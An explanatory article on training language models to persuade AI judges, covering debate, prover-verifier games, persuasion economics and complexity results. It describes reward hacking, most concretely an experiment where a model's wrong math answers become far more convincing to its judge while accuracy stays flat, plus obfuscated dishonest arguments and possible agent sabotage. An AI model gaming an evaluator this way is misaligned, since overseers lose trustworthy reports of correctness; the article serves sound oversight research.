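# Does training a model to persuade an evaluator teach it to reason well or to game the evaluator?

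## How persuasion becomes a training reward, and how correctness is measured apart from it

Persuasion training rewards an AI model based on whether an evaluator, usually another AI model, accepts what the first model writes. Most work on it concerns large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The score in persuasion training comes from the evaluator's opinion, which can be wrong, whereas in mathematics or programming it can come from comparing the output with the right answer or running the code.

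A model can win more approval by solving more problems correctly or by writing wrong solutions that the evaluator fails to catch. Both raise the score, so telling them apart requires a separate measure of correctness that doesn't involve the evaluator.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the language model that evaluates its answers. In each round of training, the policy answers a batch of questions, usually writing several answers to each. The judge receives a question and an answer, with no reference solution, and returns a verdict on whether the answer is correct. A program converts the verdict into a numerical score. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In most experiments the judge is frozen, meaning that its own weights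 never change, so it cannot adapt as the policy changes.

Papers differ in how they turn the evaluator's verdict into a reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) collects eight independent votes from the judge on each answer and uses the share in favour as the reward, so six votes out of eight are worth 0.75. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rewards the rise in a receiver model's stated belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a conversation of three exchanges. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures belief at every turn from the output probabilities of a frozen model that plays the person to be persuaded, because a single score at the end of a conversation gives little information about which remark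 was persuasive. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and trains the policy to favour the accepted one. All of these reward persuasion, since the truth affects them only through the evaluator's reaction.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model's judgment sets the reward. The main alternative is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of language models, introduced the name. In RLVR, a fixed function checks the output, for instance by matching the final answer to a mathematics problem, and gives a set reward if the output is correct and none otherwise. RLVR needs known correct answers or some other mechanical check.

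### Why use a judge at all

If an answer key exists, a developer can train on it directly. Kenton and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own experiments, which use mathematics problems with known answers but withhold those answers from debate training. They use the withheld answers to track how training goes, and the problems stand in for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising a long document or a coding agent's log, doing open-ended research, or weighing conflicting values. Using a judge also saves the developer from building a separate reward function for every task.

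The older motive for rewarding persuasion is that some tasks are too hard for a person to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks that a person can demonstrate from tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. On a third kind of task, a person cannot tell a good result from a bad one even on inspection, because the flaw is too subtle. Asking for a plain verdict fails on these tasks, so the paper proposes that models argue in front of the person to bring out the flaw. The same problem arises if developers use last year's model to judge this year's, because the judge will tend to be weaker than the model it judges.

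Some developers want persuasion for its own sake, as in negotiation, an example Wei and colleagues mention. Rewarding a reader's acceptance can also be useful when an answer key is available, because rewarding only correctness doesn't encourage a model to write solutions that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right wrote solutions that people had trouble evaluating under time pressure.

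### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one policy tries to persuade one evaluator and has no opponent. Some papers call this consultancy, especially when the evaluator can question the policy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as this evaluator. Nobody in the arrangement has a reason to point out errors, so when the evaluator misses a mistake, the reward counts the answer as a success.

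Debate training adds an opponent. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, two models receive a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The debate is part of training, and afterward the model can simply state its answer. Many later experiments give the two sides different roles, with a generator writing a solution and a critic arguing against it. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues (2026), a single model plays both roles under different instructions, and the critic's reward is 1 − r when the generator's is r.

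The remaining arrangement rewards an explainer for what a weaker model can do with its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, train a large prover against a small verifier, which scores how convincing each solution is from 0 to 1. Half the time the prover plays a helpful role and must be convincing and correct. The rest of the time it plays a "sneaky" role and must be convincing and wrong, which gives the verifier difficult examples to learn from. The explainer in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gets a higher reward when a student model assigns a higher probability to the known solution after reading the explanation. A second term in the reward discourages explanations that raise this probability without a chain of steps the student could have followed. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) applies a similar idea to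 choosing between pictures. Half the reward for content depends on making the right choice, and half on how strongly a frozen "listener" model favours the right picture when given the reasoning.

These explainer experiments all use known answers in the reward, while most single-persuader and debate experiments do not. A good result from an explainer may therefore come partly from the known answers as well as from the reader, and it does not transfer directly to tasks where nobody knows the answer.

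### Assigned sides and chosen answers

Experiments also differ in who chooses the answer the persuader defends. In many studies of consultancy, the researchers choose it. In the standard design, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, the persuader is assigned one of the candidate answers to defend, and that answer is correct in half the cases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, run every question twice, once for each side. They intend this as a worst case, a stand-in for training on feedback from people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the persuader chooses which answer to defend.

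The judge's accuracy means different things depending on whether the persuader is assigned a side or picks its own. Suppose a persuader is so skilled that the judge always agrees with it. If a coin toss assigns the sides, the judge is right half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) anchors some of its trend lines at this point, a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. In open consultancy, the persuader picks its own answer, so the judge is right as often as the persuader is. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues (2024), the model's own choice was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so an equally gullible judge would score far higher there.

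Incentives also differ between a policy that is assigned a side and one that chooses its own answer. With an assigned side, the policy can raise its reward only by arguing better, and in half the cases it is defending a false answer. Wei and colleagues use a fixed side throughout, with a policy that plays a prosecutor in historical criminal trials and always seeks a conviction. A policy that chooses its own answer can raise its reward by being right more often, but also by picking whichever answer is easiest to persuade the evaluator of, which may not be the answer it would give if asked directly. Kenton and colleagues (2024) do not test for this in their open consultancy, because they built it from the assigned-side transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's direct answer.

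Debates differ in whether both debaters choose their positions. Irving and colleagues let each debater state its own answer, and the two answers may be the same. With a generator and a critic, only the generator chooses, and the critic's reward pushes it to oppose the generator's solution even when that solution is correct.

### What a persuasion reward might teach

If the judge accepts more of a policy's answers as training goes on, the policy may have learned to get more answers right. Getting more answers right raises the reward if the judge accepts correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and it is the result RLAIF's designers hope for.

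The model may have learned sound reasoning, in the sense that its written steps support its answer. This is separate from getting the answer right, since a guess can be correct and a derivation with two errors can still reach the right number. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress that a checker of final answers cannot distinguish a rigorous deduction from a lucky guess with an invented justification. This weakness affects RLVR as much as any judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) instruct their judge to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, and they acknowledge that their accuracy figures don't measure how the policy reached its answers.

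The policy may have learned to present its solutions more clearly. When a solution becomes easier to check but its content stays the same, a competent reader will accept it more often if it is right and spot the flaw sooner if it is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues call solutions legible to a reader when the reader accepts the correct ones and is not fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. Smooth prose that makes every solution look right does not meet this definition, because the reader would accept the wrong ones too.

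The policy may instead have learned to exploit the evaluator. Wang and colleagues list the common ways to do this: length, deferential formatting, an authoritative tone, and agreement with whatever the reader seems to believe. These features often accompany good answers in the examples an evaluator learned from, and they are easier to produce than good answers. A policy can also exploit the evaluator more subtly, without stylistic tricks, by producing wrong solutions whose errors are in places the evaluator does not check.

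Several of these changes can happen in the same training run. Checking answers against a key distinguishes an increase in correct answers from an increase in wrong answers that persuade the evaluator. Someone has to examine the steps to tell whether the reasoning is sound or only looks sound, and other readers have to see the solutions to tell whether they are clear or only appeal to one judge.

### Reward hacking and collusion

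In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from a proxy, which the training algorithm maximises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very hard to meet. If every randomised policy is allowed, it holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance because it is the same for all behaviour.

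Practically any judge is therefore hackable in this sense, which makes the label less informative than it sounds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) ties the idea more closely to training by using the starting model as the reference. In its account, the proxy and the true reward are correlated at first, optimisation breaks the correlation, and the trained model ends up worse than the starting model.

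Studies of persuasion training often use the term more broadly, for any case in which the reward rises because of the judge's errors while performance on the intended goal stays flat or gets worse. The broader usage makes sense here because a policy whose approval rises sharply while its accuracy stays flat has not gotten worse, but its reward no longer tracks what the developer cares about.

Collusion is coordination between trained parties, or between a persuader and its evaluator, that raises their rewards without making the answer more accurate. Debaters with strictly opposed rewards cannot both gain within a single debate, but a joint reward like the one *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) gives two cooperating models at least creates a common interest. A shared blind spot, by contrast, is a kind of wrong answer that many independent judges accept without coordinating. If three judges from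 different companies all pass the same faulty proof, the most likely reason is that they learned from similar text and overlook similar things. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and weaker evidence of correctness than one would expect from the number of judges.

### Measuring correctness with a hidden answer key

To measure correctness separately from persuasiveness, researchers train the policy on questions with known answers but hide those answers from both the judge and the training algorithm. A separate program compares the policy's final answers with the answer key and records the results, which are not used in training. Zhou calls this arrangement a hidden anchor.

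Each answer then carries two labels, correct or wrong according to the key and accepted or rejected according to the judge. Accuracy is the share of the policy's answers that are correct. (Studies of debate also report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, which is a different quantity.) The acceptance rate is the share that the judge accepts. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The four are tied together by simple arithmetic:

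acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The policy's reward tracks the acceptance rate. The judge–truth gap is the acceptance rate minus accuracy, and it measures how much the judge overstates the policy's success. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it is at most 10 percentage points for a policy that is right 90% of the time and at most 80 for one that is right 20% of the time.

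Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 200 are correct both before and after training. These numbers are rounded from an experiment by Zhou on school mathematics.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 192 of 200 (96%) | 194 of 200 (97%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 520 of 800 (65%) | 728 of 800 (91%) |
| Acceptance rate | 71% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Judge–truth gap | 51 points | 72 points |
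| Matthews correlation coefficient | about 0.27 | about 0.09 |

In the formula, the starting acceptance rate is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.712, and the final one is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.922. A developer who looked only at the reward would see a model improving from 71% to 92%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 210 more, and 208 of those are wrong.

The same figures show why training can drift this way. At the start of training, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one of ordinary quality raises the chance of acceptance from 65% to 96%, a gain of 31 points. Making the wrong answer completely convincing raises it from 65% to 100%, a gain of 35 points. Correcting the answer therefore increases the reward slightly less, and on a hard problem the policy may be unable to do it. After training, a correct answer's chance of acceptance is only 6 points higher than a wrong one's, so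 the reward does little to move the policy back towards correctness.

The last row of the table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, a score from −1 to 1 for how well the verdicts track correctness. A value of 1 means that every verdict is right, 0 that the verdicts have no relation to correctness, and −1 that every verdict is wrong. Write TP for correct answers accepted, FN for correct answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected. Then

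MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (192 × 280 − 520 × 8) / √(712 × 200 × 800 × 288), or about 0.27, before training and (194 × 72 − 728 × 6) / √(922 × 200 × 800 × 78), or about 0.09, afterwards. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the measure because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four categories. Plain judge accuracy can be high even when the judge does badly in some of them. A judge that rejected all 1,000 answers in the example would be right 80% of the time but would not help identify the correct ones.

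Kenton and colleagues (2026) use a falling MCC as their working definition of reward hacking. This is reasonable, but MCC also depends on how often the policy is right. If the judge's true-positive rate stays at 96% and its false-positive rate at 65%, the MCC is about 0.39 when half the policy's answers are correct and about 0.24 when 97% are. The MCC can therefore fall because the policy has become very accurate, even if the judge is no easier to fool. A rise in the false-positive rate on comparable questions is more direct evidence that wrong answers have become more convincing.

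Researchers can make these measurements without training a model. In best-of-N selection, they sample N outputs from an unchanged model and keep the one the judge scores highest. Raising N selects more strongly for whatever the judge favors, and an answer key hidden from the judge shows whether the selected answers are also correct more often. This method takes less compute than training and serves as a stand-in for it, but it does not change the model's weights, so it can only select from what the model already writes. The selection pressure also depends on who chooses. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had the debating model itself choose the most persuasive of four arguments, which selects less directly for arguments that exploit the judge's particular errors than letting the judge choose.

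## What theory predicts about rewarding persuasion

In economists' standard model of persuasion, a sender controls some information and a receiver makes a decision after seeing it. The sender cares only about which decision the receiver makes, while the receiver wants to decide correctly. In persuasion training, the policy is the sender and the judge is the receiver. The model shows how much a sender can gain without lying, even when the receiver reasons perfectly. Computer scientists have since studied a setup in which a weak judge listens to two strong opponents.

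### One sender and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result.

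If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because the 30% chance of guilt is below the 50% she needs to convict. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best investigation reveals only part of the truth. It always points to guilt for a guilty defendant, but for an innocent one it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

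| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge can work out that half of the 60 defendants whose results point to guilt are actually guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

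The judge gains nothing from this investigation, because she decides 70 of 100 cases correctly and would have done equally well by acquitting everyone. On the previous section's measures, her false-positive rate is about 43%, the judge–truth gap is 30 points, and her MCC is about 0.53. Verdicts can therefore track the truth moderately well and still be no more accurate than a fixed rule.

The prosecutor succeeds because Bayes's rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, restricts only the average of the judge's beliefs. Her belief in guilt ends at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. Raising her belief to 50% changes the verdict, while lowering it to 0% does not hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted at 30% anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that the receiver is certain she is right when she decides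 against the sender, but often only barely convinced when she decides in the sender's favour.

The prosecutor can get fewer innocent defendants convicted if the judge is stricter. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, he can get at most about 33 of every 100 defendants convicted (0.3 / 0.9), and only about 3 of those 33 are innocent.

The form of the reward matters too. When the judge can only accept or reject, a persuader does best by pushing the judge's belief just past the threshold for acceptance. Other rewards rise in proportion to the judge's belief, such as the one Wei and colleagues use, which is the rise in stated belief. If the judge is perfectly rational and starts with well-calibrated beliefs, its belief cannot rise on average, so no amount of training could push the average reward above zero. If the average does rise above zero, the judge either started with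 inaccurate beliefs or reasons badly about what it reads.

Persuasion training is riskier than the example in two ways. A language model can write anything, while the prosecutor cannot misreport his results. The judge in court also knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, but a frozen judge does not adjust as the policy changes. If the judge in court wrongly assumed that every investigation reveals the truth, the prosecutor could run a test that always points to guilt, and she would convict all 100 defendants.

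### When silence counts against the sender

The receiver does much better when the sender already has the facts, can prove them, and chooses which to show. *Good news and bad news* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

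In a simpler case, a product has a quality grade from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the salesman can show a certificate of the grade or keep quiet. If the buyer assumed that silence meant an average grade of 5.5, every salesman with a grade of 6 or more would show his certificate. Silence would then mean a grade between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only a salesman with a grade of 1 has nothing to gain by showing his.

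Milgrom proves the general result for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. He uses a strict version that rules out a buyer who ignores relevant reports. The salesman can always get the estimate his data support by showing everything, so he never accepts a lower one. The buyer's estimates cannot exceed the truth on average, because she understands how he chooses what to report. Since her estimates are never too low and cannot be too high on average, they must match the data every time. The salesman therefore discloses everything relevant to her decision in every such equilibrium.

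The result holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets her verify "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported, so she is not fooled, but she learns less than she would from seeing all *N*.

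A language model's judge is usually closer to this limited buyer. Mathematical solutions are a favourable case, because a reader can notice a missing step and reject the solution. On a question about history or policy, the judge has no list of what a complete answer would contain, and the model being trained can choose from many true remarks. If the judge is frozen, it also has to be sceptical before training begins.

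### Adding a competitor

A natural remedy is to let someone with the opposite interest speak too. In the courtroom example, a defence lawyer who could order his own tests would want to clear the 30 innocent defendants whom the judge convicts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant facts, again assuming that the parties can prove what they disclose.

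They find that a decision-maker may not need competition between the parties if she is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, because scepticism towards a single party can be enough. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But it can reduce or even remove her need for sophistication and prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

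These findings favour debate over single-persuader training when the judge is naive, because debate gives the two sides directly opposed rewards. But debating models can invent facts as well as omit them, so each side must be able to refute the other's false statements and supply what the other left out.

### The argument for debate

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game. They also hope that ordinary training can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without the restriction.

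They support the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, an algorithm replaces the human judge and decides whether a statement is true. The algorithm must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The range of questions the judge can settle depends on how much information the debaters give it.

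| What the judge hears | What it can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Problems it can solve itself | P |
| The question and one persuader's evidence | Problems whose solutions it can check | NP |
| A claim and an opponent's reply | Problems where some claim survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| A debate with polynomially many turns | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take | PSPACE |

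The second row corresponds to single-persuader training. For the last row, Irving and colleagues prove that any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters produces the right answer. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. Perfect play in turn-limited Go, for example, is in PSPACE, and a novice who cannot evaluate a champion's opening move can still count the score at the end of the game.

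A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. A full justification of an answer may branch into a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but each debater picks the branch most damaging to the other. If both play perfectly, the result on that one branch is evidence about the whole tree.

### A small debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims 7. She must split each disputed range in half and state a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her earlier claim. Bob then chooses the half he disputes.

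| Disputed range | Alice's count for each half | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge now tests whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but her false total would still have forced a false count in at least one half at every stage. If she had said 6 and split the ranges truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to dispute and would have lost. The judge only had to do four additions and test one small number.

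Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all the numbers up to 2⁴⁰⁰ takes about 400 rounds. The debaters' work grows much faster. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2²⁰⁰ steps on that range, far more than any computer could carry out. Alice cannot compute the true total, and if she guesses, Bob cannot tell which half of her count is wrong. The theorem covers this case only because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

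### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into this limit in 2020 while testing debate rules with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found remedies for many of the tricks that dishonest debaters used. For instance, when a debater made an ambiguous statement and later claimed whichever meaning suited them, the remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement, which would not know how the debate had gone since. They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments.

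An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the error.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that such a number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in practice. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. A debater who could always tell could factor the number by narrowing the range step by step.

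Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest side could explain to the judge that testing for primality is easy and factoring is hard. They were more concerned by the physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that they could not distinguish from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the procedure. A debater defending a false answer soon has false premises to build on, without having to know which ones are false.

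An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. It too may have many steps that must all hold, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there is an error somewhere without naming it. Checking steps may not reveal which kind of argument it is, because almost every step in the dishonest one is also correct. The honest debater cannot always offer a shorter argument, because an expert may know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson doesn't share, and explaining these takes many more steps.

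Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a debated argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. This is a much weaker guarantee than the one Irving and colleagues derived for debaters with unlimited computing power. The evidence for the weaker guarantee comes from examples that people deliberately constructed, so it shows that the strategy exists but not how often a trained model would discover it.

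### Debates that an honest side can afford

One reply is to restrict debate to arguments the honest debater can fully check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require a protocol to take little computation for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

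In their model, human judgment is an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Only the judge's questions go to an actual person. The debaters can also consult the oracle, which represents a model's ability to predict what people would say. A protocol succeeds if two conditions hold. When the right answer is yes, the honest debater arguing for yes must win with probability at least *c*, for some *c* above one half, whatever the opponent does. When the right answer is no, the honest debater's opponent must win with probability at most *s*, for some *s* below one half.

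The first theorem covers the case where a person always gives the same answer to the same question. For a computation that needs *T* steps and an amount of memory *S*, the honest debater's work is at most proportional to *T* log *T*, which is little more than doing the computation once. The judge's own computation is at most proportional to *S* log *T*. A person answers a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. In the paper's example of a model that drafts a legal contract, a person would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, because the debaters point to the passage in dispute.

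Further theorems in the paper cover human judgments that vary at random and models that propose their own solutions. The older method of halving the disputed range failed when chance was involved. A dishonest debater simulating chance events could choose outcomes that each looked plausible but together were extremely unlikely, and no single step would reveal the fraud. When judgments vary, the honest side no longer wins every time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes an error as unlikely as the developer wants.

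The paper also explains why a single persuader would not be enough. In complexity theory, one untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem if the verifier can question it. That result requires a mathematically exact definition of the task, so it fails when the verifier has to rely on a black box such as human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two provers compete. Separate work covers the theory of provers trained alongside a learning verifier.

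All of this depends on the demanding assumption that the model can write out its reasoning, possibly at great length, in a form that people could verify in full given enough time and care. Obfuscation is less of a threat under this assumption because the honest debater can check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the assumption may fail. A computation that is short in the model's own terms can be too long for the model to write down in terms a person could judge. The debaters would then have to explore the long version selectively, by breaking the problem into subproblems, and the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano found would return.

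### Asking for probabilities

The same three researchers address that difficulty in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In older recursive debates, Alice breaks a problem into subproblems and answers each, and Bob must pick out a wrong answer. In the new protocol, Bob has the easier task of estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the debaters receive rewards in every round.

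Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being correct, which fits his view that there is an error somewhere. To beat him, Alice must find a step where his estimate is clearly off, but she doesn't know where the error is either. That ignorance protected her in the older debates, but here it makes it hard for her to win. The proof formalizes this using computational indistinguishability, which means that no feasible computation can tell Bob's estimates apart from the truth.

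The protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, but only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that its main conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. This condition is needed because even if all 1,000 of Alice's steps are correct, Bob can assign each one a probability of 99.9%. Alice can reply only that the right figure is 100%, and the difference is too small for most judges to settle. Barnes and Christiano found that the honest physics arguments they examined often required the judge to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

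Prover-estimator debate therefore stops a dishonest debater from winning by obfuscation, but it doesn't guarantee that a true answer wins when its only support is a long and fragile argument. Whether this is a serious loss depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### From ideal play to trained models

The debate theorems describe what happens when the honest side plays a winning strategy, but they do not show that training will find one. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees it, and they describe how training could cycle. Both debaters might learn to be honest and point out flaws, then forget how to catch lies because there are none left to catch. One debater could then return to lying and win for a while. A related worry is that practical training only gets close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that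 debaters near the optimum will miss some arguments without deliberately misleading anyone, but they call this far from a solid argument.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) turns these gaps into explicit requirements for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The system here is an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work. The paper separates the claim that the agent has become good at the debate game from the claim that being good at the game makes it mostly honest. It also calls for exploration guarantees during training. Without them, a policy could settle on a dishonest strategy because neither side tried the argument that would expose it.

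The judge's mistakes are a separate problem, which perfect play can make worse. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it equals 7 × 13). There are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice can claim 26 if she adds the extra one to every range that contains 91. Bob can trace her error only to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. If she said 25, Bob could dispute the ranges containing 91 and beat her. Both debaters do best by defending the answer that follows from the judge's error. Because the debaters choose where the debate ends, a mistake about one number out of 100 can decide it, though the same mistake would hardly matter if debates ended at random numbers.

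The one experiment Irving and colleagues ran shows a milder version of this effect. They used a fixed image classifier as the judge and had two players, one honest and one lying, argue over which handwritten digit was in a picture. The players could only reveal real pixels, so they could not fake evidence. They were not trained; a search program chose their moves. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When the players chose the pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, the figure fell to 74.4%.

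The lies that still succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was partly because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not rule out an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

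## Training one model against a judge on questions with known answers

A language model rewarded only for a judge's approval might learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts, like the successful lies in the digit game. Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

A single model from the open Qwen3 family acts as both policy and judge. In each round it writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then scores each answer, together with its working, from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou runs two rounds and repeats the experiment with three random seeds.

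The accepted answer in a pair can be wrong. If all four answers to a question are wrong, an answer key produces no pair because there is no correct answer to prefer. The judge produces a pair whenever it accepts some of the four and rejects the others, which trains the policy to prefer one wrong answer to another. The judge initially accepts about 65% of wrong answers, so if its verdicts were independent, about 81% of these all-wrong questions would yield a pair.

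On the 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge–truth gap ended at 73.5 points and varied by about a point between seeds. When Zhou extended training to five rounds and checked a set of 128 questions, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

### Why acceptance rose

Because the model judges itself, training might have made it a more lenient judge. To check this, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers written before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers barely changed. Since the judge was the same both times, the wrong answers must have become more convincing.

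A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge–truth gap changed by less than 1 point. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflated acceptance therefore comes from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO itself. The control's small accuracy gain also shows that even training on the answer key did little to improve this policy.

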